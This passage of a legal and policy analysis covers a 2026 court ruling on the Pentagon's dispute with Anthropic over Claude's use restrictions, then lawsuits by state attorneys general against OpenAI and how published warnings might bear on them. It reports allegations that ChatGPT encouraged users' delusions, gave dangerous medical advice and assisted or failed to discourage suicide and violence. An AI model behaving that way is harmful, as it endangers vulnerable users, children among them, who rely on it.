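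Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, thought the 2018 law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court and has an interest in the outcome, but its concern applies to any supplier whose contract limits how customers use a product.

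Both sides accept that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and Lin's order still allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. They disagree about whether it may also stop its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. The government has a reasonable concern, because Claude could otherwise enter its systems as part of another company's product, with Anthropic's restrictions attached. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already appear to deal with risky subcontractors, and that the Pentagon never explained why those rules were inadequate.

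Neither court held that a developer must permit every lawful use. But while the September ruling stands, a developer that insists on a restriction can lose both the Pentagon and its contractors as customers. A small company that depends on defence work would find it hard to take that risk, even for a restriction based entirely on test results.

### What warnings could do for OpenAI in court

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants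 to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

OpenAI has published a great deal about its models' faults, in system cards and elsewhere, and could argue that it misled nobody. The strength of that defence would depend on who saw the warnings. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, said in its 1983 policy statement on deception that fine print might not correct a misleading claim, because people may notice only the headline. State laws differ, but many follow similar principles. A paragraph in a long system card would therefore probably do little to offset a prominent promise of safety, though a plain warning that parents had to read before opening a child's account would do more.

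The wording of a warning also matters. A user told that ChatGPT can make mistakes would expect it to get a date wrong, but would hardly expect it to agree with a delusion. OpenAI would be in a stronger position if it had warned of that specific danger before the harm occurred and had not contradicted the warning in its advertising.

The states could also use the same documents against OpenAI. If a system card described a fault that the company's pages for families left out, the omission would support a claim of deception. Ball found this kind of gap in what Anthropic told parents about its age checks.

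Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will discourage companies from testing. To avoid this, a court could penalise the misleading promise and give the company credit for the disclosure. A warning would still be a poor defence against the most serious allegations, because a child, or an adult in the middle of a delusion, may be unable to act on it. The states could therefore reasonably ask what OpenAI changed in ChatGPT once it knew of the danger.
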